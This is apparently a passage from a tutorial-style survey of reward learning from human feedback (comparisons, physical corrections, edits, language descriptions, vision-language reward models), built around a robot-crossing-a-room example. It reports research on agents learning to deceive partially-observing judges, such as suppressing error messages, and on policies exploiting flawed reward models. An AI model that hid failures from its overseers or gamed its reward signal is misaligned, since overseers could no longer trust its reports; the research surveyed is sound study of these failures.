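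Longer behaviours can be hard to compare under either model. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained agents to follow spoken-style instructions in a virtual house, in five-minute episodes. Two episodes could involve different rooms, tasks and conversations, and the team likened comparing them to comparing apples and oranges. Raters instead watched one episode and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. The team converted each mark into a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same episode, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons. The final agents succeeded 92% as often as humans in the same role. This method seems closer to regret than to summed reward, since a mark of progress records that the agent's situation has improved.

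### Same answer, different reasons

A user who minds both the rug and the vase would choose A over C to save the vase, and a user who minds neither would choose A because it is quicker. After this answer, the robot gives their two reward functions probabilities of 0.33 and 0.29, so it can hardly tell these users apart. It also lowers the probability that the user minds the rug from 0.50 to 0.37, which makes its estimate worse if the user does mind the rug.

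For a single user, further questions can resolve this. Pooling answers from many users creates a harder problem, because the reward model's input usually doesn't include who gave which answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Their example is a college admissions chatbot that learns from its users' comparisons. Most users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grant, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

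The paper proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it beats another. Suppose four in five users care only about the rug and one in five cares only about the vase. If path B is blocked, the robot has to choose between A and C. C wins because four in five users prefer it. But each of them gains only 2 points from C over A, while each minority user loses 12, so C has the lower average return, at −10 against −9.2 for A. Comparisons record which option a user prefers but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general no algorithm can recover average returns from such data. The ranking is correct if hidden context affects every option in the same way, like random noise. The researchers also warn that simply favouring strong preferences would give the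 most extreme users more influence.

Their method has the reward model predict a range of values for each option instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that hidden context matters for that option. They tested it on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers, in which half the raters' choices were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They also tested each reward model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

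| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of values, both pooled, options scored near the bottom of their range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range penalises answers that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. The table shows the better of two versions, and the other reached 20.3%. Without the pessimistic scoring, both did worse than the standard model. The method also measures how much of the variation in value the visible features explain. In one version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two pooled. A designer can't tell from a low share why the answers conflict,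 because disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person both count as hidden context.

### When the judge can't see everything

People can also give misleading answers because they missed something. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a judge who sees only part of what happened and fills in the rest from their own beliefs. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula, but uses the return they expect given what they saw instead of the actual return. Standard training ignores this difference, so it rewards the agent for behaviour that looks good to the judge.

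Suppose C is one step shorter than before, and the user judges from a camera that can't see the vase, assuming a 10% chance that it broke on B and the same chance on C. The user then values B at −9 and C at −8, so training favours C, whose actual return is −17. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better because it makes the judge overestimate it more, whether or not it intends to deceive.

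A more suspicious user, who thinks the vase has an even chance of being broken, values B at −13. The robot can now do better in training by taking a 10-step route that shows the intact vase to the camera. The user correctly values this route at −10, but reassuring them loses 2 points. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

They prove that if partial sight leads training to prefer a policy worse than the truly best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what the judge sees depends only on the state of the world and not on chance. In their main example, an agent installs software and a person judges it from the log. A trusting judge teaches the agent to suppress error messages. In a similar task, the agent learns from a suspicious judge to print long logs that people don't want to read.

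Giving the learning algorithm the judge's beliefs helps only sometimes. In four tests with simulated judges, it led to the best policy three times, though the researchers attributed one of those to luck. Standard training never did. In the failed case, a successful installation looked the same to the judge whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so comparisons could reveal only the average value of the two outcomes. The robot on camera has the same problem with B and C. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many easy judgements from partial views with a few from a full view that take more effort. In the robot example, the user could sometimes walk over and look at the vase.

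### Asking for reasons

A robot can also ask users why they prefer one option. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two options is better overall and which is better on each feature, such as colour or weight. They apply the Bradley-Terry loss to both kinds of answer and minimise a weighted sum of the two losses.

After choosing A over C, our user could add that C was better for the rug and A was better for the vase. If these answers are independent and β is still 1, the probability of the correct reward function rises from 0.33 to 0.56. The probability that the user minds the rug recovers from 0.37 to 0.59.

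Peng and colleagues also ask people to describe in words which features mattered, and infer that the unmentioned features didn't. The algorithm then swaps the values of those unmentioned features between the two options and keeps the person's choice as the label. If there are six features and the person mentions one, a single answer can generate up to 31 extra comparisons.

They tested the method on invented mushrooms with six features and on flights with eight. In simulations, it needed fewer examples than ordinary comparisons to learn accurate rewards, especially when only one or three of the six mushroom features mattered. For the flights, they collected descriptions written by people and used GPT-4 to pick out the relevant features. The method again did better than comparisons alone.

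A study with 36 people gave similar results. Each participant answered 30 questions about mushrooms, using a reward function the researchers supplied. Those who compared every feature found the task harder than those who made only overall comparisons (p = 0.02), and took longer (p = 0.03). Those who also described what mattered showed no significant increase in difficulty, time or frustration. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing is more natural, but each group had only 12 people and, oddly, people found a longer list of questions easier. A larger study might well find that describing adds difficulty, time or frustration.

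The riskiest part of the method is inferring that a feature the user doesn't mention didn't affect their choice. Suppose the user sees the robot take a path that crosses the rug and breaks the vase, and says that B was better "because of the rug". The algorithm swaps the state of the vase and concludes that the user would rather have a broken vase than two steps on the rug. For this user, the broken vase is actually 6 points worse. Peng and colleagues limit such errors by swapping only values that appear in the pair, instead of assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters. Their method also needs a list of features to ask about, and assumes that the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each feature.

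## Corrections

A user who sees the robot heading for the rug can push it away without waiting for it to ask a question. A correction can also introduce behaviour that the agent would not have offered, whereas a comparison limits the user to two options supplied by the agent, even if neither is good.

Demonstrations and corrections both let a person introduce new behaviour, but a correction starts from the agent's own attempt. Correcting is usually less work, but the agent learns less from it about what the attempt already got right. In a small grid example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot learns from a demonstration that the goal is worth reaching, because the person could have demonstrated a path that ended elsewhere. The robot can't learn this from a push that corrects its path, because every path a push could produce ends at the same goal.

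### What a push teaches

Suppose the robot is on path A and the user pushes it onto path B. The user could have left it alone or pushed it onto path C, so the option set contains all three paths. With β at 1, the choice formula gives these probabilities:

| Reward function | Probability of a push onto B | Posterior after the push |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0, v = 0 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| g = 0, v = 10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
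| g = 2, v = 0 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| g = 2, v = 10 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The probability that the user minds the rug rises from 0.50 to 0.86, and the probability that they mind the vase rises to 0.64.

The robot learns about the vase because the user did not choose path C. A user who cared only about the rug would have liked C just as much, but one who also cares about the vase would almost never choose it. A method that turns the push into a comparison between A and B loses this information.

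If the user could only push the robot towards B from where they were standing, the push gives no evidence about the vase, and the robot's estimate should have stayed at 0.50.

### From one push to a whole trajectory

When someone pushes a real robot arm at one moment, the robot has to work out the whole movement they want, without a short list of paths to choose from. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) treat the push as information about how the robot should do its task. Robots had traditionally treated pushes as disturbances and returned to their original behaviour as soon as the person let go.

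The method has three steps, which the robot repeats while it moves. It first estimates the trajectory the person wants by bending its current plan:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ A⁻¹ U

Here ξ_R is the robot's planned trajectory and ξ_H is the one the person seems to want. U lists the person's force at each time step, which is their push at the current step and zero at all others. The number μ sets how far the trajectory bends, and the matrix A sets how the push spreads to earlier and later points.

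If the matrix A treated every point separately, a push would move only the pushed point and leave a spike in the path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the method, uses a matrix that ties each point to the ones before and after it. For example, if a push moves the middle point of a seven-point path by 3 cm, the two points next to it move by 2 cm, the next two by 1 cm, and the ends stay where they are.

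In the second step, the robot compares the two trajectories feature by feature. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the height of a cup above a table. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the robot changes the weights θ by

θ_new = θ_old + α (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

where Φ is the total of each feature along a trajectory and α is the learning rate. If the person's trajectory contains more of a feature than the robot's, its weight goes up. In the third step, the robot plans a new trajectory with the new weights.

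Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from the assumption that people noisily choose high-reward trajectories but also prefer ones close to the robot's plan, because larger changes take more effort. The effort term drops out because it is the same for every θ. Calculating the full posterior would take too long for a moving arm, so the robot keeps only its best estimate of θ.

In the room, pushing the robot from path A to path B removes two steps on the rug. If the robot starts with g at 0 and keeps the penalty for each step fixed, each push raises its estimate of g by 2α. B becomes the better path once g exceeds 1, so the robot switches after one push if α is 0.6 and after three if α is 0.25.

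The estimate of v doesn't change, because neither path breaks the vase. To make the calculation fast enough, Bajcsy and colleagues replace the sum over everything the person could have done with an approximation around the robot's own plan. This approximation leaves out path C, so the robot loses what it could have learned from that path about the vase. The loss seems acceptable for a robot that must react in milliseconds, but a slower system could recover the information afterwards.

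A robot that learns a reward from a correction, instead of just following the bent path, also applies that reward to parts of the task that the person never touched. If someone pushes the robot away from one obstacle, its new plan keeps a greater distance from the next one too. Losey and colleagues simulated a robot carrying coffee over a laptop. The learning robot needed four corrections to avoid the laptop, fewer than a robot that only bent its path needed. They also compared the fast rule with a slower method that tracked probabilities for two possible rewards. When the simulated person behaved as the robot assumed, the slower method had a normalised regret of 0.55 and the fast rule 0.62.

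### The 2017 user study

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people with technical backgrounds, who pushed a robot arm as it carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, held it too high above a table in another, and passed it over a laptop in the third. Before each task, the researchers showed participants the movement they should teach and asked them to intervene as little as possible. Each participant used both the robot that learned from pushes and one that yielded to them but then returned to its original path.

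With the learning robot, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got a better result (p < 0.0001 for each). They rated how well it understood them at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. However, they didn't find the learning robot any easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

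The study shows convincingly that a robot shouldn't ignore pushes. It provides less evidence about how well robots interpret them, because the baseline couldn't learn at all and each task had only one feature that needed correcting, so the robot had little chance to draw the wrong conclusion.

### Pushes that change too much

People find it hard to change only one feature of a robot arm's motion when they push it. Someone who pulls the arm down to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup or bring it closer to their own body. The rule above updates every feature that changed, so the robot treats the accidental change as intended.

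Suppose the user in the room shoves the robot off the rug in a hurry and it ends up on path C. The robot infers that the user wants a trajectory that includes breaking the vase, and its estimate of v falls below zero, which means it treats breaking vases as good. Using the full choice formula with the same three paths would be worse, because the formula treats such a large mistake as almost impossible. The probability that the user minds the vase would drop from 0.50 to less than 0.0001.

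Losey and colleagues propose updating only one feature at a time, the one the push changed most. They simulated a person who wanted a cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards themselves as well. This person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated only one. With a simulated person who made no mistakes, the two rules worked equally well.

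The one-feature rule depends on how the designer scales the features. If both "on the rug" and "vase broken" run from 0 to 1 over a whole path, the shove onto C changes each by 1, and the robot has no basis for picking the rug. The rule also assumes that people want to change only one thing at any moment. Someone who wants a cup both lower and more upright has to make two separate corrections, though both can be made during the same task. Another solution is to let the user explain the push in words, as in a method called QuickLAP.

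### Pushes about something the agent can't represent

The robot can't choose the right feature if it lacks the one the person cares about. Suppose the robot's reward function leaves out the vase and a sofa blocks path B. The robot sets off on path C, and the user pushes it onto path A to save the vase. As far as the robot can tell, the push added two steps on the rug and made the trip shorter. It may conclude that the user likes it to walk on the rug.

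Tracking uncertainty over the candidate rewards doesn't prevent this. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues instead have the robot check whether any candidate explains the push well, based on how efficient the push was. If the person could have produced the same change in the known features with much less force, they were probably trying to change something else.

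The robot first finds the weakest push u* that would have had the same effect on the known features as the actual push u. It then estimates how rational the push looks:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push. Suppose there are two directions, and the robot's only feature is the height of a cup above the table. A person pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 4 sideways. Pushing 3 units straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so β̂ is 2 / (2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. If the sideways force had been only 1 unit, β̂ would have been 1.

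A low β̂ suggests that the push was about a feature missing from the robot's reward function. To learn which values indicate a missing feature, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct a robot arm, then calculated β̂ with and without the relevant feature in the reward function. The robot uses these data to estimate the probability that a new push is about a feature it can represent. It makes almost the full update if that probability is high and almost none if it is low.

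They then tested the method with 12 participants. When people corrected a feature that the robot lacked, its regret was significantly lower than with the standard rule (p = 0.001), and participants noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). When the robot had the feature, the researchers found no difference in regret, although 12 people are too few to rule out a small loss.

The test can fail to distinguish a clumsy push from one about a missing feature, so the robot may learn least from the people who find it hardest to push accurately. The test can also miss a push that does concern a missing feature. In the vase example, the user moved the robot onto the rug by the most direct route, so the push looks like an efficient correction from someone who wants the robot on the rug more.

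Even when the test works, it only stops the robot from learning something false. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which develops the approach further, acknowledges that the robot still doesn't learn the behaviour the user wanted. For that, somebody has to add the missing feature, or the robot needs a way to learn new ones.

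### Stopping the robot, or leaving it alone

A stop signal is a limiting case of a correction in which the user can only keep the robot where it is.

To calculate what it can infer from a stop, the robot needs to know the penalty for not finishing. Suppose the user stops it after two steps of path A, just before the rug, and the penalty for failing to cross the room is 6 points. The stopped trajectory is worth −8, the same as path B. With β at 1, the probability that the user minds the rug rises to 0.88, as it would after a comparison between A and B. If the penalty is 20 points, the same stop raises that probability to 0.98, because the user gave up more to keep the robot off the rug. In both cases, the probability that the user minds the vase stays at 0.50.

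Many methods use even less of this information. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, criticises earlier work for treating interventions as simple penalties or extra demonstrations, without modelling why the person stepped in at that moment. A person may intervene before anything has gone wrong because they expect a mistake. Bıyık describes a method called MILE that models this decision. In simplified form,

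P(intervene) = N(gain − c)

where the gain is how much better the person's preferred action is than the one they expect from the robot, c is the effort of intervening, and N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

This model also lets the robot learn when the user does nothing, although doing nothing is strong evidence of approval only when intervening is easy. Suppose the user watches the robot set off on path A, expects it to continue, and leaves it alone. If the penalty for intervening is 1 point, the probability that the user minds the rug falls from 0.50 to 0.16, because someone who minded would probably have stepped in to save 2 points. If the penalty is 3 points, the probability falls only to 0.46.

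### Edits to text and code

When an agent produces text or code, a correction is an edit. For example, someone asks a writing assistant for an email, changes what they don't like in the draft and sends the result. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a language model on records of such edits. Users make these edits because they need the result themselves, so developers don't have to pay for them, as they usually do for comparisons of responses.

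Suppose the robot writes down its plan, "Cross the room by the shortest path", and the user changes it to "Cross the room around the rug". Misra and colleagues describe three ways to learn from this edit:

- The edited text can be a target to imitate. The model learns to produce it from the original request, as if the user had written a demonstration.
- The two texts can form a preference pair, with the edited version as the better one. The researchers train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model without first fitting a separate reward model.
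- The amount of editing can be a cost. Here the user made three single-word changes to a seven-word draft, for a cost of 3/7, or 0.43. A second model learns to predict this cost, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write drafts that need little editing.

To analyse imitation and preference pairs, the researchers assume that people are more likely to edit a worse text into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to how much more often an ideal model would write the better one. Under this assumption, edit pairs follow a Bradley-Terry formula, even though the second text in each pair depends on the first. The researchers also assume that the user edits any given draft into the best possible response with probability at least γ.

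Imitation works well when γ is high. If γ is 0.8 for every request, the edited texts are at most 20% as far from the ideal distribution of responses as the drafts were. If γ is 0.1, they may still be 90% as far away. Collecting more edits doesn't reduce the remaining distance, because the model learns to imitate the edited texts that users settled for.

Preference pairs only require the edited text to be better than the draft, not ideal. But the pairs have to be varied enough to distinguish good models from bad ones. The cost method doesn't depend on these assumptions about how people edit. It is most efficient when a simple rule can predict the cost and the original model already writes near-ideal responses reasonably often.

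The experiments covered email writing and summarisation, with another language model playing the user. This simulated user had hidden preferences, such as a brief style or a question-and-answer format, that varied with the source of the article. It edited each draft to satisfy all of its preferences in one set of training data, and only a random subset of them in the other. The researchers tested every model on a user who made complete edits. The table shows how much editing the drafts still needed on average, relative to their length, so lower is better.

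| Training method | Summaries, complete edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, complete edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

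Imitation did much worse on summaries when the training edits were partial, as the theory predicts. Training on preference pairs suffered less from partial edits, but with complete edits it produced summaries that needed more editing than the untrained model's. Models trained on pairs tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions before testing. This seems to be a problem with the training method rather than with the content of the edits.

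Combining imitation and preference pairs in one training objective gave the best summaries, but didn't consistently help with emails. The last row of the table comes from training the three models separately and letting an algorithm try each one, then favour the one whose outputs need the least editing. This method wasn't the best in any column, but it was never more than 0.16 behind the best. The largest gap was about the same for the combined objective, compared with 0.58 for imitation alone and 0.87 for preference pairs alone.

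The pattern was similar when a different language model played the user during testing. But no human edited anything in these experiments, and the researchers didn't run the cost method because it was too hard to implement, so their claims about learning from costs are supported only by theory.

### Edits that stop at "good enough"

Real users often stop editing before a text is as good as it could be. The simulated user also made partial edits, but it left out different preferences each time, so every preference eventually appeared in the data. A real person is more likely to fix the worst problems and leave the same minor ones every time.

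Suppose someone always corrects factual mistakes in their emails but never changes the stiff tone. A model that imitates the edited emails learns both the correct facts and the stiff tone. In a preference pair, both versions are stiff, so the pair contains no information about tone. The edit cost doesn't include tone either, because the user never put any effort into changing it. None of the three methods can therefore discover that this person would prefer a warmer style. The theory excludes such cases by requiring γ to be above zero, meaning the user must sometimes produce the ideal email.

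Drafts that the user doesn't edit raise the same difficulty. Imitation treats them as perfect examples, and the cost method assigns them zero cost. A preference pair of two identical texts gives the model no information. Bıyık's model of intervention suggests a more cautious interpretation, that any remaining flaws mattered less to the user than the effort of fixing them.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how much a flaw matters. Deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an email, while renaming a variable can change many lines of a program without affecting what it does. Misra and colleagues' theory allows other ways of measuring edits, so a developer could give more weight to changes in meaning. But to find the flaws that people routinely leave in, it would probably help to ask a few users to edit some drafts as thoroughly as they can.

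## Descriptions of world states

A user can give a state description, such as "the vase should be in one piece", before the robot has moved and without knowing which paths it could take. Other kinds of remark are easy to confuse with it:

| Remark | Kind | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| "The vase should be in one piece" | State description | Which states the user wants |
| "Take path B" | Instruction | What the robot should do |
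| "I hate it when things get broken" | General preference | What the user cares about, in any room |
| "The vase is plastic" | Fact about the world | What will happen if the robot hits the vase |

The grammar of a piece of feedback does not reliably show these differences. "Keep the vase standing" is an imperative, but it counts as a state description because it names no action. "Keep off the rug" is also a state description, although it concerns every state along the way and not just the last one.

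### Instructions and descriptions

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) compare instructions with what they call descriptions. Each description gives the reward of a single feature, such as "blue is worth −2", so it is a very precise statement of general preference rather than a description of a world state.

The setting is mushroom picking. Nine kinds of mushroom differ in features such as being green or spotted, and a mushroom's reward is the sum of the values of its features. Each patch contains three kinds. A guide who knows the values makes one remark to a tourist, who then picks one mushroom in each of H patches. The guide can see only the first patch. A tourist who hears an instruction picks the named mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A tourist who hears a description discards every reward function that conflicts with it and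 chooses using the rest. The value of a remark is

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

where U_present is the expected reward in the first patch and U_future is the average over all 84 possible patches.

When H is 1, instructions achieve the best possible average reward of 1.75. Descriptions come close, because one feature is often enough to identify the best of three mushrooms, but they fall further behind when there are more mushrooms to choose from. As H grows, descriptions become better than instructions, because knowing the value of blue helps in any patch with blue mushrooms, while an instruction is useless in a patch without the named mushroom. Similarly, "take path B" is ideal for crossing the room once but doesn't help once a sofa blocks that path.

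Sumers and colleagues had 99 people each advise 28 tourists using drop-down menus. As predicted, people preferred instructions for tourists who would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions for those who would then visit one or three more patches.

The researchers then compared ways of interpreting the 2,772 remarks. A literal listener uses only what a remark says, while a pragmatic listener infers the speaker's values from their choice of that remark over the others. In new patches, the literal listener earned 0.79 on average. A pragmatic listener that also inferred how far ahead the speaker was thinking earned 0.94. Two pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91.

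The gains came mainly from instructions, which, taken literally, contain no information about other mushrooms. People also described features truthfully, even when exaggerating a value would have led the tourist to pick better mushrooms. Both findings suggest that a robot can take descriptions more or less at face value. However, the menus removed a major difficulty by ensuring that both sides knew exactly what each remark meant.

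### From words to rewards

To learn from a state description, a robot must ground the words by working out how well each state fits them, then turn that fit into a reward. If the robot has a sensor for the vase, the designer can subtract v from the reward whenever the vase is broken. But the description doesn't specify v, so the robot still has to learn how large a detour is justified to keep the vase intact.

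Where no sensor exists, researchers use vision-language models, which process images and text together. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, and Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, both used CLIP models. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers and a sentence into another, and its training makes the two lists similar when the sentence fits the image. Rocamonde and colleagues used this similarity as the reward:

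r(s) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is the vector for a camera image of state s, and y is the vector for the description. The reward is highest when x and y point in the same direction.

A simulated humanoid trained with descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including the splits and the lotus position. It succeeded at "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP did not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may have made standing on one leg impossible.

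Success depended heavily on the model and on how the scene looked. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest CLIP model available, and the success rate with three smaller ones was 0%. With the simulator's original colours and camera angle, the rate was 36%. More realistic colours and surfaces raised it to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. The reward also improved when the researchers added a neutral description, "a humanoid robot", and gave less weight to aspects of the image unrelated to the difference between this description and that of the goal.

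A description of a world state can specify something for the robot to achieve, such as a pose, or something to preserve, such as "an unbroken vase." The vase is already unbroken when the robot starts, so a robot rewarded only for matching this description could get the maximum reward by standing still. A description of something to preserve therefore has to be combined with a reward for the task.

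### Scoring whole attempts

Later systems often judge a video of a whole attempt instead of single images. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) rate from 1 to 5 how far a robot got with a task described in words. They tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot and found none that did well across all tasks.

Robot datasets contain few failures to learn from, so Lee and colleagues created some by pairing videos of successful attempts with different instructions or by cutting the videos short. The two models they trained on such data came first and fourth of the 22, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. A real robot did better when trained with scores from the larger of the two than with scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as with scores from people.

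A score should also stay the same when the user words the same wish differently. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting the task while keeping the video fixed. Some rewrites only replaced words with synonyms. Others switched between naming an action and describing a goal state, as in "put the radish in the bowl" and "the radish should be in the bowl". The table shows how often a video received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5), depending on the wording.

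| Model | Contradictory scores, synonyms | Contradictory scores, action or goal state | Average error in points, action or goal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 61% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 30% | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 16% | 0.97 |
| RoboReward 4B | 3% | 9% | 0.46 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3% | 11% | 0.45 |

Most models' results depend on whether the user gives an instruction or a state description, even when both mean the same thing. The RoboReward models have an advantage because Jeung and colleagues took the test videos from the RoboReward benchmark. Newer general-purpose models may be more consistent, but neither greater size nor explicit reasoning reliably helped in these tests.

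The contradictions also led to worse decisions. When each model had to pick the best of 20 attempts at a task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose attempts whose true scores averaged 3.98. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the same average error but chose attempts averaging 3.22, barely better than the 3.16 from picking at random.

Averaging scores over several wordings reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them, and it required extra queries. Jeung and colleagues also trained a small model with a penalty for scoring rewrites differently, which cut its rate of contradictions on the action and goal-state rewrites from 20% to 6%. It isn't clear how much of this drop came from the penalty, because RoboReward 4B reached 9% without one.

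### What happens under training

A score can be less reliable when it is used to pick the best of several finished attempts than when it is used for training, because a robot in training can find new ways to raise it. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 robot-scoring systems on 1,117 videos. The best final scores were good enough for selecting whole attempts, but scores given during an attempt depended more on how far along it was than on whether the wanted state held. One common test of such scores checks that later moments in a successful demonstration score higher, so any score that rises with time will pass. On path C, such a score could keep rising after the vase broke.

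None of the 27 systems indicated when the camera did not capture what mattered. A human judge who can't see the vase has the same problem, but can at least say they aren't sure.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) shows how training can make such errors more common. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer, and its reward was the probability of success estimated by Robometer, a reward model. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer and failed the task 10.9 points more often. When the reward was instead the simulator's own record of success, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which could be chance. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% of trials before training to 24% after training with Robometer.

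The explanation is that training increases any outcome that scores better than the outcomes it replaces. If a penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, the best policy obeys

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / η)

where a smaller η lets training change the policy more. Suppose the robot does almost nothing in 70% of attempts and scores 0.1. It opens the right drawer in 15% and scores 0.8, and the wrong one in 15% and scores 0.7. With η at 0.5, successes rise to 34% and wrong-drawer failures to 28%, even though the score ranks the two correctly.

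A designer could easily miss this because the success rate rose and Robometer was good at separating successes from failures overall, as most failures involved little progress. But it was hardly better than chance at telling a success from a wrong-drawer failure. The rule uses only attempts made before training, so a designer can apply it in advance. In a second task, where the robot had to stack a particular cube, Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training in that arrangement raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69%.

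They also found a fix, which was to redraw each video with every object the instruction didn't name back in its original position, and score the redrawn version. The robot then got no reward for opening the wrong drawer, and the increase in wrong-drawer failures almost disappeared. This works well for drawers but would be risky in the room with the vase. If the instruction mentions only the far side of the room, the redrawn video would show the vase intact even after the robot had smashed it.

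### Literal and pragmatic readings

Even a robot that grounds every word correctly has to decide what to infer from the words the user left out. Suppose the user can say "keep the vase standing", which allows paths A and B, or "keep off the rug", which allows B and C, or nothing, which allows all three. The user cares about both but mentions only the vase. If the robot averages the reward over the paths each remark allows, and β is 1, the choice formula gives these values:

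| Reward function | Probability of "keep the vase standing" | Posterior after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0, v = 0 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| g = 0, v = 10 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| g = 2, v = 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| g = 2, v = 10 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

The probability that the user minds the vase rises from 0.50 to 0.74, as it should. The probability that they mind the rug falls to 0.44, because someone who minded it would have been more likely to mention it. This small error changes the robot's behaviour. Before the remark, the expected return was −8 for both A and B. It is now −7.75 for A and −8 for B, so the robot takes path A and the user gets −10.

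A literal listener would rule out path C without changing its beliefs about the rug, so it would still have no preference between A and B. The pragmatic listener does even worse when the user has more possible requests to choose from. If the user could also have asked for both at once, which only path B satisfies, the probability that they mind the rug falls to 0.26. This calculation assumes that the user considered the longer request and that making it would take no more effort.

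A user who doesn't mention a feature may be taking it for granted, so it seems safer not to treat silence as evidence that they don't care about it, unless the robot has asked. A pragmatic reading is still useful for interpreting what the user did say. Rocamonde and colleagues expect descriptions that leave out too much to remain a problem even with better models, especially for complex tasks. They recommend discussing the task with the user and monitoring the trained agent independently.

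### The right state by the wrong means

Describing only the end state is convenient when the user doesn't know the best route, but it can also permit routes they would reject. Paths A and B end in the same scene, with the robot across the room and the vase standing. If the reward depends only on a picture of that scene and the number of steps, path A earns more reward because it is shorter. The robot could also keep the vase intact by locking it in a cupboard.

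A video shows how the robot reached the end state, but it helps only if the description or the model's training covers the unwanted behaviour. Liang and colleagues cite a study on a real robot in which learned reward models gave too much reward to unsafe behaviour that human judges rejected. The user can add "and keep off the rug on the way", but must first think of the rug, as an engineer must when writing a reward by hand.

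### Vague words

"Leave the room tidy" could mean that the vase should be standing, that the rug should be clean, or both. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call such terms soft and define softness as the variety of valid interpretations a description allows. They studied descriptions of texts, such as "original", which can refer to ideas, style or structure. People broadly agreed on which descriptions were softer, and they interpreted those descriptions in more varied ways.

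The user may not have a precise meaning in mind for the robot to uncover. Holter and colleagues point out that people often notice distinctions only after seeing how someone else applies their words. Their system estimates how soft a description is and asks questions when the answers seem useful enough to justify asking. It then writes short programs that measure the attribute and that the user can inspect and change.

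The vagueness of a description matters only when its possible meanings call for different actions. In the room, the robot doesn't need to ask what "tidy" means as long as path B is open, because B satisfies every interpretation. If a sofa blocks B, the robot has to choose between the rug and the vase, and asking becomes worthwhile.

### Telling the user what the robot inferred

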